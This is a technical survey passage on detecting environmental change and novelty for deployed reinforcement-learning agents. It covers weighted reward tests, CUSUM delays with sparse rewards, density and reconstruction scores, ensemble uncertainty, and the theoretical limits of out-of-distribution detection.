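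Real rewards are rarely normal, and Greenberg and Mannor have a weaker result for that case. As the number of episodes in the window grows, the weighted sum becomes at least as powerful as the plain mean, because the total over many independent episodes approaches a normal distribution. The size of the advantage is

$$G^2 = \frac{a\,b}{T^2}$$

Here $a$ is the sum of the entries in the inverse covariance matrix $\Sigma_0^{-1}$, and $b$ is the sum of the entries in $\Sigma_0$. To detect the same small fall with the same probability, a test of the mean needs about $G^2$ times as many episodes, where $G^2$ is never less than 1. In the two-step example with independent rewards, $G^2$ is $(10/9) \times 10 / 4$, or about 2.8.

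The gain exceeds 1 only if the rows of the covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$ have different sums, so that some steps contribute more than others to the variance of the total reward. Greenberg and Mannor conclude that the gain grows with the spread of the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the variances along its uncorrelated directions. This is a useful rule of thumb but not strictly true. Two rewards with equal variances and some correlation have different eigenvalues, yet the test weights them equally and $G^2$ is exactly 1. The published proof doesn't cover this case because it relies on the false assumption that the entries in a row of an orthogonal matrix can't add up to zero.

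### Changes that affect part of an episode

Few changes lower every reward equally. When Greenberg and Mannor altered gravity, body mass and the cost of actions in HalfCheetah, some changes lowered the reward fairly evenly through the episode and others mostly during particular stretches. Their partial degradation test assumes that the mean falls at a fraction $p$ of the steps and stays the same at the rest. It works as follows:

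1. Subtract the nominal mean from each reward.
2. Multiply the resulting vector by the inverse covariance matrix.
3. For each position in the episode, add up the results from all episodes in the window.
4. Add together the smallest of these totals, keeping a fraction $p$ of them.

The experiments used $p = 0.9$, so the test discarded the most favourable tenth of each episode, which is reasonable for a monitor meant to detect only losses. For normally distributed rewards, the test is nearly optimal when the fall in rewards is small.

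A third version, the mixed degradation test, runs both the partial test and a test of the plain mean and uses the more extreme result. The paper's main text also includes Hotelling's test, a standard test for a shift of the mean in any direction, but the appendix omits it. BFAR calibrates the combination as a whole, so each component has a slightly stricter threshold.

### Experiments on three simulated tasks

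Greenberg and Mannor used A2C, a standard learning algorithm, to train an agent for each of three tasks. They then fixed each agent's policy and recorded its rewards in the nominal environment.

| Task | Steps per episode | Nominal episodes recorded | Steps averaged together | Changes tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | 3,000 | 10 | Action cost, noise on actions, pole length, pole mass |
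| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 10,000 | 25 | Action cost, body mass, gravity |
| Humanoid | 200 | 5,000 | 20 | Action cost, leg size |

Averaging neighbouring rewards shrinks the covariance matrix, from 1,000 rows to 40 in HalfCheetah, and makes it easier to estimate. For each change, the agent completed 100 runs of 30 or 50 episodes. Nominal episodes preceded each run, so the detector's window at first contained mostly data from before the change, as it would in deployment. The comparison tests were the plain mean, Hotelling's test and a CUSUM that divided each reward by the standard deviation for its step. BFAR set every threshold for a false alarm rate of 5% per run.

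In every run, the new tests detected increases in action cost in all three tasks and noise on the actions in Pendulum, usually within a few episodes. The three rivals missed most of these changes. The useful window length depended on the size of the change. When the action cost in HalfCheetah rose by 30%, the detector raised the alarm quickly with a window of 5 episodes, but a 10% rise required a window of 50.

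In single tests on HalfCheetah, the three rival methods sometimes did better with only the first 100 steps of an episode than with one complete episode, or even ten. The later rewards vary more, so including them at nearly full weight added more noise than evidence. The same happens in the two-step example, where the first reward alone falls by one standard deviation but the unweighted sum of both falls by only 0.63 standard deviations.

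In Pendulum, shortening the pole raised the average reward, but the weighted tests still detected a deterioration because rewards fell at the steps with the largest weights. Lengthening the pole lowered some rewards but slightly raised the heavily weighted ones, so the uniform test failed to detect the deterioration.

Both results follow from the weights of 1 and 1/9 in the two-step example. If the first reward falls by 0.5 and the second rises by 3, the total per episode rises by 2.5, but the weighted sum falls by 0.17. If the first rises by 0.5 and the second falls by 3, the total falls by 2.5, but the weighted sum rises by 0.17.

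The partial test can ignore a rise at some steps, and it worked under stronger gravity in HalfCheetah. It failed in Pendulum because the weights there differ so extremely. In the two-step example, multiplying by 1/9 reduces a fall of 3 in the second reward to only 0.33, which is lost in the ordinary variation of the first reward's contribution, whose standard deviation is 1 in the nominal environment. Only the mixed test gave at least reasonable results for every change in all three tasks, so it is the safest of the three tests when nobody knows what will change.

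Greenberg and Mannor welcome the alarm for the shorter pole as an early warning, since a slight change may grow into a damaging one. The alarm is less clearly useful in a system that halts, because it would have stopped a policy that was earning more reward than before. Operators who want to stop only for a real loss of return would have to test the plain mean and accept its weakness.

The method doesn't need a very large set of recordings. In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor found that weights estimated from 100 episodes were noisier than those from 10,000, but detection rates were similar for the two changes they tested, a 30% rise in action cost and a 10% cut in gravity. However, all three tasks give the agent an informative reward at every step. Greenberg and Mannor also compared reward tests only with one another, not with detectors that use other signals.

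### When reward comes only at the end

In the gridworld with the key and the door, the agent gets much less information from rewards. For simplicity, suppose every episode lasts 500 steps and the only reward comes at the last step, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first 499 rewards are always 0, so their variances and covariances are all 0. The covariance matrix then has only one nonzero entry, which makes it singular. A singular matrix has no inverse, so the weights $W$ don't exist.

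Designers often fix a matrix that can't be inverted by adding a small number $\delta$ to its diagonal. Here that would only hide the problem, because each of the 499 empty steps would get an enormous weight of $1/\delta$, which would make the gain calculated from the formula for $G^2$ enormous too. That gain depends on the rewards at those steps falling below 0 when the environment changes, but they stay at 0 whatever happens to the agent.

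It makes more sense to drop the empty steps and keep one number per episode. The covariance matrix is then a single variance $\sigma^2$, the weight is $1/\sigma^2$, and $G^2 = (1/\sigma^2)(\sigma^2) = 1$, so the test only compares success rates. Greenberg and Mannor acknowledge in the 2020 version of their paper that with a very sparse signal, each episode is in effect one sample.

The test also can't raise an alarm before an episode ends. After 499 steps of an episode that is about to fail, the agent has received the same rewards as after 499 steps of a successful one. If episodes end at the goal, a detector could partly overcome this by using the time elapsed, since an agent that nearly always arrives by step 30 and has received nothing by step 60 is probably in trouble. This wouldn't help with lava, which ends the episode immediately.

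How long detection takes depends on how much each outcome reveals. Suppose the agent's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6. A CUSUM designed for this change adds $\ln(0.6/0.9) = -0.405$ to its total for every success and $\ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.386$ for every failure. After the change, the total grows on average by

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.311$$

per episode. This is the KL divergence between the new and old outcomes, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the operator accepts about one false alarm per 1,000 episodes, the threshold is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9. Dividing by 0.311 gives a delay of about 22 episodes, or 11,000 steps. In that time the agent fails about nine times.

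The same calculation for other success rates shows how strongly the delay depends on the size of the fall:

| Success rate after the change | KL divergence per episode | Delay in episodes | Delay in steps | Failures before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.044 | 156 | 78,000 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 0.311 | 22 | 11,000 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 1.033 | 7 | 3,300 | 5 |
| 0 | 2.303 | 3 | 1,500 | 3 |

These figures are approximate, since the formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms. They are also optimistic, because each row assumes a test designed for that success rate. The CUSUM designed for a rate of 0.6 needs five failures in a row to reach its threshold, rather than three.

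A more reliable agent is easier to monitor. If its success rate falls to 0.6 from 0.99 instead of from 0.9, the delay is about 6 episodes, because each failure is much stronger evidence of deterioration. A signal available at every step can still detect the change much sooner. A score whose mean rises by 1.2 standard deviations carries 0.72 nats per step. With the same limit on false alarms, equivalent to one per 500,000 steps, the delay would be about 18 steps if the scores were independent.

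Designers can narrow the gap by recording intermediate achievements, such as whether the agent holds the key by step 100 and has opened the door by step 250. The test works on any number recorded at fixed points in an episode, even one the agent wasn't trained on. If the key no longer opens the door, the agent misses the second milestone, which reveals the problem halfway through the episode. If the lava lies beyond the door, the agent reaches both milestones as usual and then dies without warning.

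### Delayed and unmeasured rewards

Even a dense reward can arrive late. Suppose a delivery robot makes one trip an hour and learns the customer's verdict a day later. For the first 24 trips after a change, the incoming verdicts all concern earlier trips, so no statistical method can detect the change from them. If the success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the alarm comes after about 46 trips, instead of 22 without the delay, and the number of failures before the alarm doubles to about 18.

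Prompt and frequent rewards don't guarantee quick detection either. Zollicoffer and colleagues left reward tests out of their study partly because even a dense reward may have to decline for some time before a detector can recognise the decline. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) measures this lag. In 168 trials with disturbances, the median delay was 184 observation windows for a reward monitor and 42 for a monitor based on the paper's own measure of how the agent and its environment interact. The paper's explanation is that reward combines effects over whole episodes, so damage has to accumulate before the total changes noticeably.

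The comparison may exaggerate the difference because the reward monitor used a simple threshold of three standard deviations. The experiments in Pendulum show that a better weighting of the same rewards can achieve much more. The direction of the result is still plausible, since a disturbance has to alter individual transitions before it can alter the return.

A harder problem arises if nobody measures the reward after deployment. A trained policy needs only observations to choose its actions, so the system can run without a reward. In training, a simulator can calculate the reward from the exact position of every object, but a robot in a warehouse doesn't have this information. Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* describes a similar obstacle for models trained on labelled examples. To measure a change in their performance, an operator needs correct labels while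 the models are in use, and these can be too expensive or impossible to obtain.

An operator could pay someone to check only a sample of episodes, such as every tenth one. If the operator still accepts one false alarm per 1,000 episodes, that is now one per 100 checks. When the success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the alarm takes $\ln(100)/0.311$, or about 15 checks. Those checks span 148 episodes, of which roughly 59 are failures.

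Another option is to train a network to estimate the reward from the agent's observations. This removes the need for people but brings back the original weakness, because the network learned from nominal data and may keep predicting success when the camera is smeared or an unfamiliar object appears. Comparing a world model's predicted reward with the actual reward doesn't solve the problem, since the operator still has to measure it.

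### Tracing a fall in reward to its cause

When the success rate in the gridworld drops to 0.6, the cause could be lava, a smeared lens, a faulty wheel or a key that no longer fits. All four can produce the same sequence of successes and failures. Zollicoffer and colleagues object that a reward test may therefore misidentify the novelty. An operator who retrains the agent to avoid lava when the wheel is at fault will redeploy a robot that still has a faulty wheel.

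*Position* lists ordinary reasons why conditions change for deployed agents, including the seasons, ageing hardware, shifting markets and new regulations. It also notes that the goals can change. If the owners of a delivery service start to penalise late arrivals more heavily, the reward falls even though the agent and its surroundings are the same. When there are several agents, a change in one agent's policy can also alter the rewards that the others receive, as *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes.

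Separate detectors for different parts of the task could locate the change. The algorithm in *DARLING* (2026) runs one change detector on the reward for every combination of state, action and time step, and another for every state that could follow. If one raises an alarm, the operator knows which combination to check. But a small grid with 100 states, 4 actions and 50 time steps would need 20,000 reward detectors and 2 million transition detectors. *DARLING* is also meant for agents that are still learning, and it probes the environment at intervals. A fixed policy repeats a few routes, so most of these detectors would never receive data.

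Dense rewards make the cause of deterioration easier to find, since the operator can see at which steps they fell. In tasks with sparse rewards, the operator can check milestones instead. For example, if the agent still collects the key and opens the door but no longer reaches the goal, the cause is probably in the second room. The operator can investigate after the halt, because a large enough loss of reward is a good reason to stop the agent regardless of the cause. The diagnosis matters when the operator decides how to restart.

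### Whether the alarm comes too late

Zollicoffer and colleagues raise the more serious objection that in a high-stakes environment it may be too late to recover once the reward has fallen. The lava is the clearest case, because the agent's first missing reward comes from the episode in which it was destroyed. A detector that needs several failures would therefore respond only after several robots had been destroyed.

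Greenberg, in a summary of the work with Mannor, suggests uses with equally high stakes, such as autonomous driving and automatic insulin injection. When the alarm sounds, a human driver takes over or a doctor sees the patient. The danger in these examples often builds up gradually, although they seem open to the objection. As a car's brakes wear, it stops a little later each week, and a reward for smooth and accurate braking could decline long before a crash. Whether the objection holds depends on whether the reward falls while the harm is still reversible. It may with worn brakes, but when a child runs into the road for the first time, there is no earlier dip in the reward to detect.

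Where there is time, reward monitoring has several advantages. It needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, not a model of the environment, so there is no large network that might fail on unfamiliar input. It runs outside the agent, so an operator can add it to a finished product without access to the policy. It also needs little computation. Greenberg and Mannor's six tests together took 10 minutes per scenario to process thousands of episodes on a single processor core. Even a device that never restarts, such as an insulin pump, can use the method if records from other pumps replace the nominal episodes.

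The main advantage of testing rewards is that they reflect performance. Repainted walls don't set off the alarm if the agent still reaches the goal, but a new kind of failure can, even if every picture looks normal. This advantage applies fully only to the plain mean, since the weighted tests can sound an alarm while the average reward is rising. The reward also covers only what its designers thought to include. If they left out damage to furniture, a robot that starts to scrape it on the way to the goal still earns a full reward.

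Using many machines shortens the detection delay in calendar time. If 100 robots share a policy and start their episodes at staggered times, the 22 outcomes needed to detect a fall in success rate from 0.9 to 0.6 can arrive within a quarter of an episode's duration. If the change affects all the robots alike, the alarm then protects most of the fleet, although about nine robots fail before it sounds. A reward test is therefore a sensible backstop for tasks in which a single failure does little harm and conditions worsen slowly. If even the first failure is unacceptable, the detector must monitor a signal that changes before the reward does.

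## Modelling familiar and unseen observations

When there is lava beyond the door, the agent's observations change several steps before it loses a reward. A detector that monitors observations can therefore raise the alarm while the agent is still safe, even if rewards are rare. Designers usually build such a detector from nominal observations alone, so that it gives a high novelty score to anything unlike them. Some also train it on examples of unfamiliar observations, which they have to collect or invent.

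### Distance from the average reading

The simplest model of familiar observations is a mean and a covariance matrix. The Mahalanobis distance, which dates from 1936, measures how far a reading lies from the mean relative to how nominal readings vary. In their LunarLander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues use its square as the score:

$$z_t = (x_t-\mu)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x_t-\mu)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of current readings, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the nominal mean and covariance. The term $\lambda I$ adds a small number to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ in case $\Sigma$ is hard to invert.

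Suppose a robot measures its speed twice, from its wheels and from its camera. In the nominal environment both measurements, suitably scaled, have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Now the wheels report 1.5 and the camera reports −1.5. Neither number is remarkable, since about 13% of normally distributed readings lie at least that far from the mean. With $\lambda = 0$, the score of the pair is

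$$z = \frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2(0.9)x_1x_2}{1-0.9^2} = \frac{2.25+2.25+4.05}{0.19} = 45$$

If both readings were 1.5, the score would be only 2.4. Only 1% of nominal pairs score above 9.2, so a score of 45 is very strong evidence of a change. Two detectors that each checked one reading would have missed this change, which may be the wheels spinning on ice.

The formula works well only if nominal readings form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. Suppose a robot's gripper is closed, at 1 cm, in half the training readings and open, at 3 cm, in the other half. The mean is 2 cm and the variance is 1 cm², so both normal positions score 1. If the gripper jams at 2 cm, it scores 0, the lowest possible value, even though that position never appeared in training.

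### Density and reconstruction

Kernel density estimation can handle the gripper. It places a small bump, called a kernel, on every recorded reading, adds up the bumps to estimate how common each reading is, and gives rare readings a high score:

$$z_t=-\log\Big(\epsilon+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_h(x_t-x_i)\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ are the $n$ recorded readings, and $K_h$ is a bump with a total volume of 1 and a width $h$, called the bandwidth. The estimated density is the average height of the bumps at $x_t$, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents taking the logarithm of zero. With bell-shaped bumps and a bandwidth of 0.25 cm, the estimated density is 0.80 at 1 cm and 0.0005 at 2 cm, so a closed gripper (1 cm) scores 0.2 and the jammed one (2 cm) scores 7.5. But with a bandwidth of 2 cm, the bumps overlap so much that the density at 2 cm (0.176) is slightly higher than at 1 cm (0.160), and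 the detector makes the same mistake as before.

A narrow bandwidth requires many recordings, and the number required grows quickly with the number of sensors. A state in LunarLander consists of six continuous readings and two flags for whether each leg touches the ground. Dividing each continuous reading into ten intervals gives four million combinations, including the flags. Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors on at most 15,000 states, from thirty episodes of up to 500 steps each. Most of the combinations are physically unusual, but a density estimate with narrow bumps would still treat many harmless states as new.

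Autoencoders can handle larger inputs, including images. An autoencoder consists of an encoder $f$, which compresses the input into fewer numbers, and a decoder $g$, which tries to restore it. Designers train both on nominal data and use the reconstruction error as the score:

$$z_t=\lVert x_t-g(f(x_t))\rVert_2^2$$

For the two speed readings, an encoder might keep only their average, which the decoder then outputs twice. Nominal readings of 1.5 and 1.3 come back as 1.4 and 1.4, an error of 0.02. The icy pair, 1.5 and −1.5, comes back as 0 and 0, an error of 4.5. But if both readings are 10, ten standard deviations above normal, the autoencoder restores them perfectly and the error is 0, while the Mahalanobis score is 105. Reconstruction typically fails this way because a rule that compresses nominal data well may also work on data far outside the training range. Mittag and colleagues warn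 that more expressive autoencoders can have this problem too.

Deep generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, can estimate the density of whole images, but they can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, a normalizing flow, which is a generative model that computes an exact density for each image, was trained on pictures of clothing and assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. The paper argues that flows learn how neighbouring pixels correlate rather than what a picture shows. A flow trained on the gridworld could likewise give a plain expanse of lava a higher likelihood than a familiar but cluttered room.

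### Uncertainty in value estimates

Many agents already contain networks that can supply a novelty score. In Q-learning, a network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The agent can compute this estimate at every step without anyone measuring rewards after deployment, even if the only reward comes at the end of the task.

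Novelty detection relies on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as more data arrive, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that more data can't remove. An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty by training several networks on the same task from different random starting weights or on different samples of the data. Training brings their outputs closer together in familiar states but not in unfamiliar ones. For example, three networks might value a step forward in an empty corridor at 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, a standard deviation of about 0.01. In front of unfamiliar lava, they might give 0.35, 0.62 and 0.80, a standard deviation of about 0.18. Dropout takes less computation and uses a single network. It runs the same input many times, switching off randomly chosen neurons each time, and measures how much the output varies.

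*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier et al., 2020) compared these methods in an early experiment with two tasks. The first was a gridworld 12 cells wide and 4 high, with two rooms. In training, the agent started in one of the five leftmost columns, and the goal lay in one of the five rightmost. Each successive test configuration shifted the starting columns one to the right and the goal columns one to the left, until the two sides had swapped by the seventh configuration. The second task was LunarLander with a landing pad that moved from the upper left towards the lower right.

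The ensembles had ten outputs on top of two shared hidden layers, and some versions added a fixed random network to keep the outputs diverse. The dropout versions passed each input through the network 40 or 80 times. Sedlmeier and colleagues labelled a step novel if its uncertainty exceeded the mean for training data by more than one standard deviation. They measured success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of novel steps detected).

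The ensembles' F1 scores in the gridworld ranged from 0.674 for the mildest change to 0.958 for the fifth configuration, the strongest change for which the paper gives scores. The best ensemble reached 0.903 in LunarLander. Dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738 in the gridworld and between 0.280 and 0.484 in LunarLander, with no clear relation to the size of the change. The ensembles' uncertainty rose as the agent's return fell. With dropout, uncertainty decreased sharply between the second and third configurations even though the return kept falling.

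The result for the mildest change is weaker than it looks, because a detector that flags every step has an F1 score of 0.667 if novel and nominal steps are equally common. But the test also required detectors to flag episodes they could not recognise as novel. Four of the five starting columns and four of the five goal columns also occurred in training, so if positions are equally likely, about 64% of the "novel" episodes began with a familiar combination, which a good detector should not flag.

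The threshold is also too low for halting. If nominal uncertainty is roughly normally distributed, 16% of nominal steps exceed the mean by more than one standard deviation, so a system that halted at the first such step would rarely finish an episode. Calibrating the threshold on whole episodes would control the false alarm rate, but the F1 scores don't show how many novelties the system would then detect.

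In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) tested ensembles, dropout and DropConnect, which switches off connections instead of neurons. They changed physical quantities in CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Pendulum, and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. They kept only changes that made the trained agent fail. This suits a study of halting, but the results don't show how often the detectors would react to harmless changes. The table lists the change on which each method had its highest AUROC in CartPole and Pendulum.

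| Task | Method | Change | Best of five trials | Mean of five trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Ensemble | Pole 4 times as long | 0.993 | 0.883 |
| CartPole | DropConnect | Gravity 8 times as strong | 0.992 | 0.824 |
| CartPole | Dropout | Push a quarter as strong | 0.780 | 0.712 |
| Pendulum | Dropout | Gravity 5 times as strong | 0.727 | 0.661 |
| Pendulum | DropConnect | Pole 5 times as long | 0.726 | 0.636 |
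| Pendulum | Ensemble | Pole a tenth as long | 0.619 | about 0.60 |

The main results in the paper are the best of five trials, and an operator who deploys one detector can't count on getting the best one. The means in the appendix are a better guide. For example, ensembles and DropConnect had nearly equal means for the longer pole in CartPole, at 0.883 and 0.880. Pendulum was difficult for all three methods, even though the changes were extreme. With dropout, uncertainty exceeded the alarm threshold in the middle of an episode even in the nominal environment.

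In Pong, stronger corruption sometimes made detection harder. The ensemble's best AUROC fell from 0.910 to 0.841 as motion blur increased, and from 0.823 to 0.634 as pixelation became coarser. The networks may all produce similar outputs when a picture has little detail left. So although high uncertainty is a reason to stop the agent, an observation may still be unfamiliar when uncertainty is low.

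### Uncertainty in newer policies

An operator who receives a finished agent often has only one network and can't retrain it ten times. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, describes a way to build an ensemble from a single trained network. It has three steps:

1. Change the weights of one hidden layer at random.
2. Refit the next layer so that its outputs on nominal calibration data stay as close as possible to the original ones.
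3. Repeat with other random changes to obtain more networks.

The resulting networks agree on the calibration data but can disagree elsewhere, because a correction that works for familiar inputs may not work for others. Quint also explains that the method misses an unfamiliar input if the calibration data happen to predict how the random change affects it, because the correction then works there too and the networks agree. The experiments covered image classifiers and models of robot dynamics, so they don't establish how well the method works for policies.

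Many recent robot policies generate actions directly, without estimating values. They often learn by imitating human demonstrations, and some output a spread of possible actions. According to *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this learned spread captures only aleatoric uncertainty and is often too narrow when conditions change. The paper instead estimates uncertainty about the weights of the network's last layer to guide exploration during further learning, but the same estimate could serve as a novelty score. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) addresses the same problem in policies that choose a robot's actions from camera images and written instructions.

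A wide spread of actions can also be misleading. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. The generated actions then have high variance, although both routes are safe and familiar. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* therefore measures entropy, which depends on how many different actions are likely and not on how far apart they are. It combines this with random network distillation, which tests whether the observation is familiar. One network has fixed random weights, and a second is trained to copy its outputs on nominal data. The score is the second network's error, which is usually larger on unfamiliar inputs. The combined method looks for consecutive unfamiliar observations together with uncertain actions, since modern policies can often handle a brief run of unusual input.

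*RAPT* (2026) monitors a walking humanoid robot by running a separate model of normal behaviour alongside the unchanged policy, partly because a learned policy can keep acting confidently in situations its training never covered. The separate model needs only one pass per step, whereas dropout and ensembles need several. It checks each sensor dimension separately as well as all of them together, so an alarm also indicates where the problem is.

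Other methods try to estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single pass through one network. Evidential models do this by predicting a whole distribution over possible answers. *probly* (2026) reports tests in which they were among the worst methods for detecting unfamiliar images, so an uncertainty estimate that takes little compute may not be a usable alarm signal.

### Training on invented novelties

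The other strategy is to model unseen observations by training a detector to separate nominal observations from examples of novelties. Designers can generate these examples in a simulator, produce them by distorting nominal data, or collect them elsewhere. This helps if the examples resemble the novelties the agent encounters later.

Designing a detector for an expected fault makes it better at detecting that fault but can make it miss others. Suppose a sensor's nominal readings are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and designers expect a fault that raises the mean to 3. The best detector for that fault raises the alarm only when a reading is high, so it would almost always miss a fault that lowers the mean to −3. With a false alarm rate of 1% per step, its threshold is 2.33 and it detects 75% of readings from the expected fault. A detector built without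 any examples of faults would have to raise the alarm for both high and low readings. At the same false alarm rate, its thresholds are −2.58 and 2.58, and it detects 66% of readings from either fault.

If the fault instead lowers the mean to −3, the second detector still catches 66% of faulty readings, but the first catches about one in 20 million. Training on an example fault made the first detector slightly better at catching that fault but almost unable to catch the opposite one. Adding the opposite fault to the training examples would solve this for one sensor, but an image has thousands of pixels and can change in far more ways than designers can list.

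Published results support this. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude from earlier research that detectors trained on labelled anomalies generally outperform others, but can overfit because nobody can label the full range of anomalies. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that detectors trained on distorted nominal images failed on certain sets of unfamiliar images, and proposed a score that needs no outliers.

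Designers can also vary the environment during training, for example by generating new room layouts or recolouring the images. The policy then works in more situations, and a detector trained on the same data raises fewer false alarms when colours change. But Zollicoffer and colleagues note that such training needs a great deal of data. It also widens the range of observations that the detector accepts. If the training rooms have floors of every colour, including orange, orange cells are no longer a sign of lava.

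Invented novelties are therefore worth using against hazards that designers expect. For example, a warehouse operator who knows that camera lenses get dirty should train a detector on images that simulate a dirty lens. A second detector trained only on nominal data can catch some unexpected changes, but the two detectors have to share the permitted false alarm rate.

### Why no detector covers every novelty

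Every detector either accepts an input or raises the alarm, so it misses any novelty that produces only accepted inputs. It could avoid this only by accepting nothing, which would halt the agent immediately.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a related result for tests that judge one input at a time. For any score, even one that uses perfect knowledge of the nominal distribution, there are novel distributions on which the test does no better than random guessing. The proof assumes that different inputs can share a score, at least over some range of scores with positive probability. This is a mild assumption for images, since a single number can't preserve all the differences between them.

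Suppose four pictures of corridors are equally common in the nominal environment and the detector scores each picture by how rare it is. All four get the same score, so if a broken camera then shows only the first picture, the scores don't change and the AUROC is 0.5. But a detector that examines several steps together would catch the fault quickly. If the nominal pictures were independent, ten identical ones in a row would occur by chance in only about one of every 262,000 sequences of ten.

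Zhang and colleagues also prove that any test of single inputs will make errors if some inputs from a novelty could also occur in the nominal environment. Such overlap is normal for reinforcement-learning agents. Before the agent opens the door, it sees the same images whether or not the second room contains lava, so no detector could use them to tell the two cases apart.

A model trained on images of clothing can give images of digits a high likelihood. One proposed explanation is that the digits have a high probability density under the training distribution but are not typical of it. In a normal distribution with 10,000 independent dimensions, for example, the density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie about 100 standard deviations from it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore tests whether an input's likelihood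 is typical, instead of just whether it is high enough.

Zhang and colleagues consider this explanation implausible because nobody would expect to draw a handwritten digit from a distribution of clothing pictures, even with infinitely many samples. The true probability of a digit should then be zero, so a high likelihood must be an estimation error. This argument is convincing for such different sets of images, though it rests on plausibility rather than proof. It also means that better models could fix the problem, since a perfect model would separate distributions that don't overlap.

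### When detection is learnable

A designer has to learn the nominal distribution from recordings. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when this can succeed. In their setting, a learner receives independent, labelled examples of nominal data but no novel data, and chooses a classifier from a given set, the hypothesis space. Detection is learnable if, as the amount of data grows, the learner's expected error approaches the lowest error that any classifier in the set could achieve. The same bound on the gap between these two errors has to hold for every combination of nominal and novel distributions under consideration.

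The difficulty is that the learner has to balance two kinds of error without seeing one of them. If $\alpha$ is the weight on novel inputs, the risk of a classifier $h$ is

$$R^\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error on nominal inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ its error on novel ones. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable only if the lowest possible $R^\alpha$ equals the same weighted sum of the lowest possible $R^{\text{in}}$ and the lowest possible $R^{\text{out}}$, for every $\alpha$ below 1. In other words, avoiding one kind of error must not require accepting more of the other.

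The gripper violates this condition if the detector can only accept a single interval of positions. The detector can avoid errors on nominal data by accepting everything from 1 to 3 cm, or avoid errors on the jammed gripper by rejecting everything, but it can't do both because any interval that contains 1 and 3 also contains 2. It is better to accept all three positions if $\alpha$ is below 1/3, and to accept only 1 cm (or only 3 cm) if $\alpha$ is above 1/3, which raises false alarms half the time. The recordings contain only closed and open grippers, so we can't use them to determine which choice is right.

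Several impossibility theorems follow from the condition. If every combination of distributions is allowed, including overlapping ones, detection is not learnable for any hypothesis space that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. Even if nominal and novel inputs never overlap, detection is not learnable when three assumptions hold: every input is rejected by at least one classifier in the hypothesis space, the space has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), and there is no limit on how many different inputs its classifiers can accept. The single-interval detector meets all three. For classifiers built from fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

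Digital sensors may meet the last condition because they have a finite number of possible readings, but that number can be enormous. A greyscale picture of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 shades has about $10^{241}$ possible versions. A guarantee that holds with enough data is of little practical use if it could require recording a large share of them.

Fang and colleagues also show that detection can be learnable if there are only finitely many possible nominal distributions and the hypothesis space fits them, or if novel images differ clearly from nominal ones in content and style. They conclude that designers need different algorithms for different situations. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to AUROC and reaches the same conclusion, so the obstacle doesn't come only from having to choose a threshold.

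Requiring one bound to cover every case is strict. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) also considers non-uniform learnability, which roughly means that the amount of data needed may differ from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under this weaker requirement. But an operator wouldn't know in advance which case applies, and so couldn't tell whether the recordings were sufficient.

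Zollicoffer and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues and the 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues to explain why a model of out-of-distribution data is hard to learn. The theorems also limit methods that model familiar data, because the learner in Fang and colleagues' setting uses only nominal data and Zhang and colleagues' result covers every test of a single input. A particular detector may still work very well against a particular novelty, such as lava in the gridworld, since the theorems only rule out a guarantee against all novelties. They also concern isolated inputs, whereas an agent's observations come in a sequence, together with the actions that led to them.

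### Three kinds of unmodelled input

The detectors in this section are meant for inputs that they receive but have no examples of, such as lava. They usually work if the input is different enough from familiar ones. They may miss lava that is the same shade as a familiar carpet, but a model that predicts the next picture may still detect it, because nothing in the previous picture and action would have led the model to predict a carpet there.

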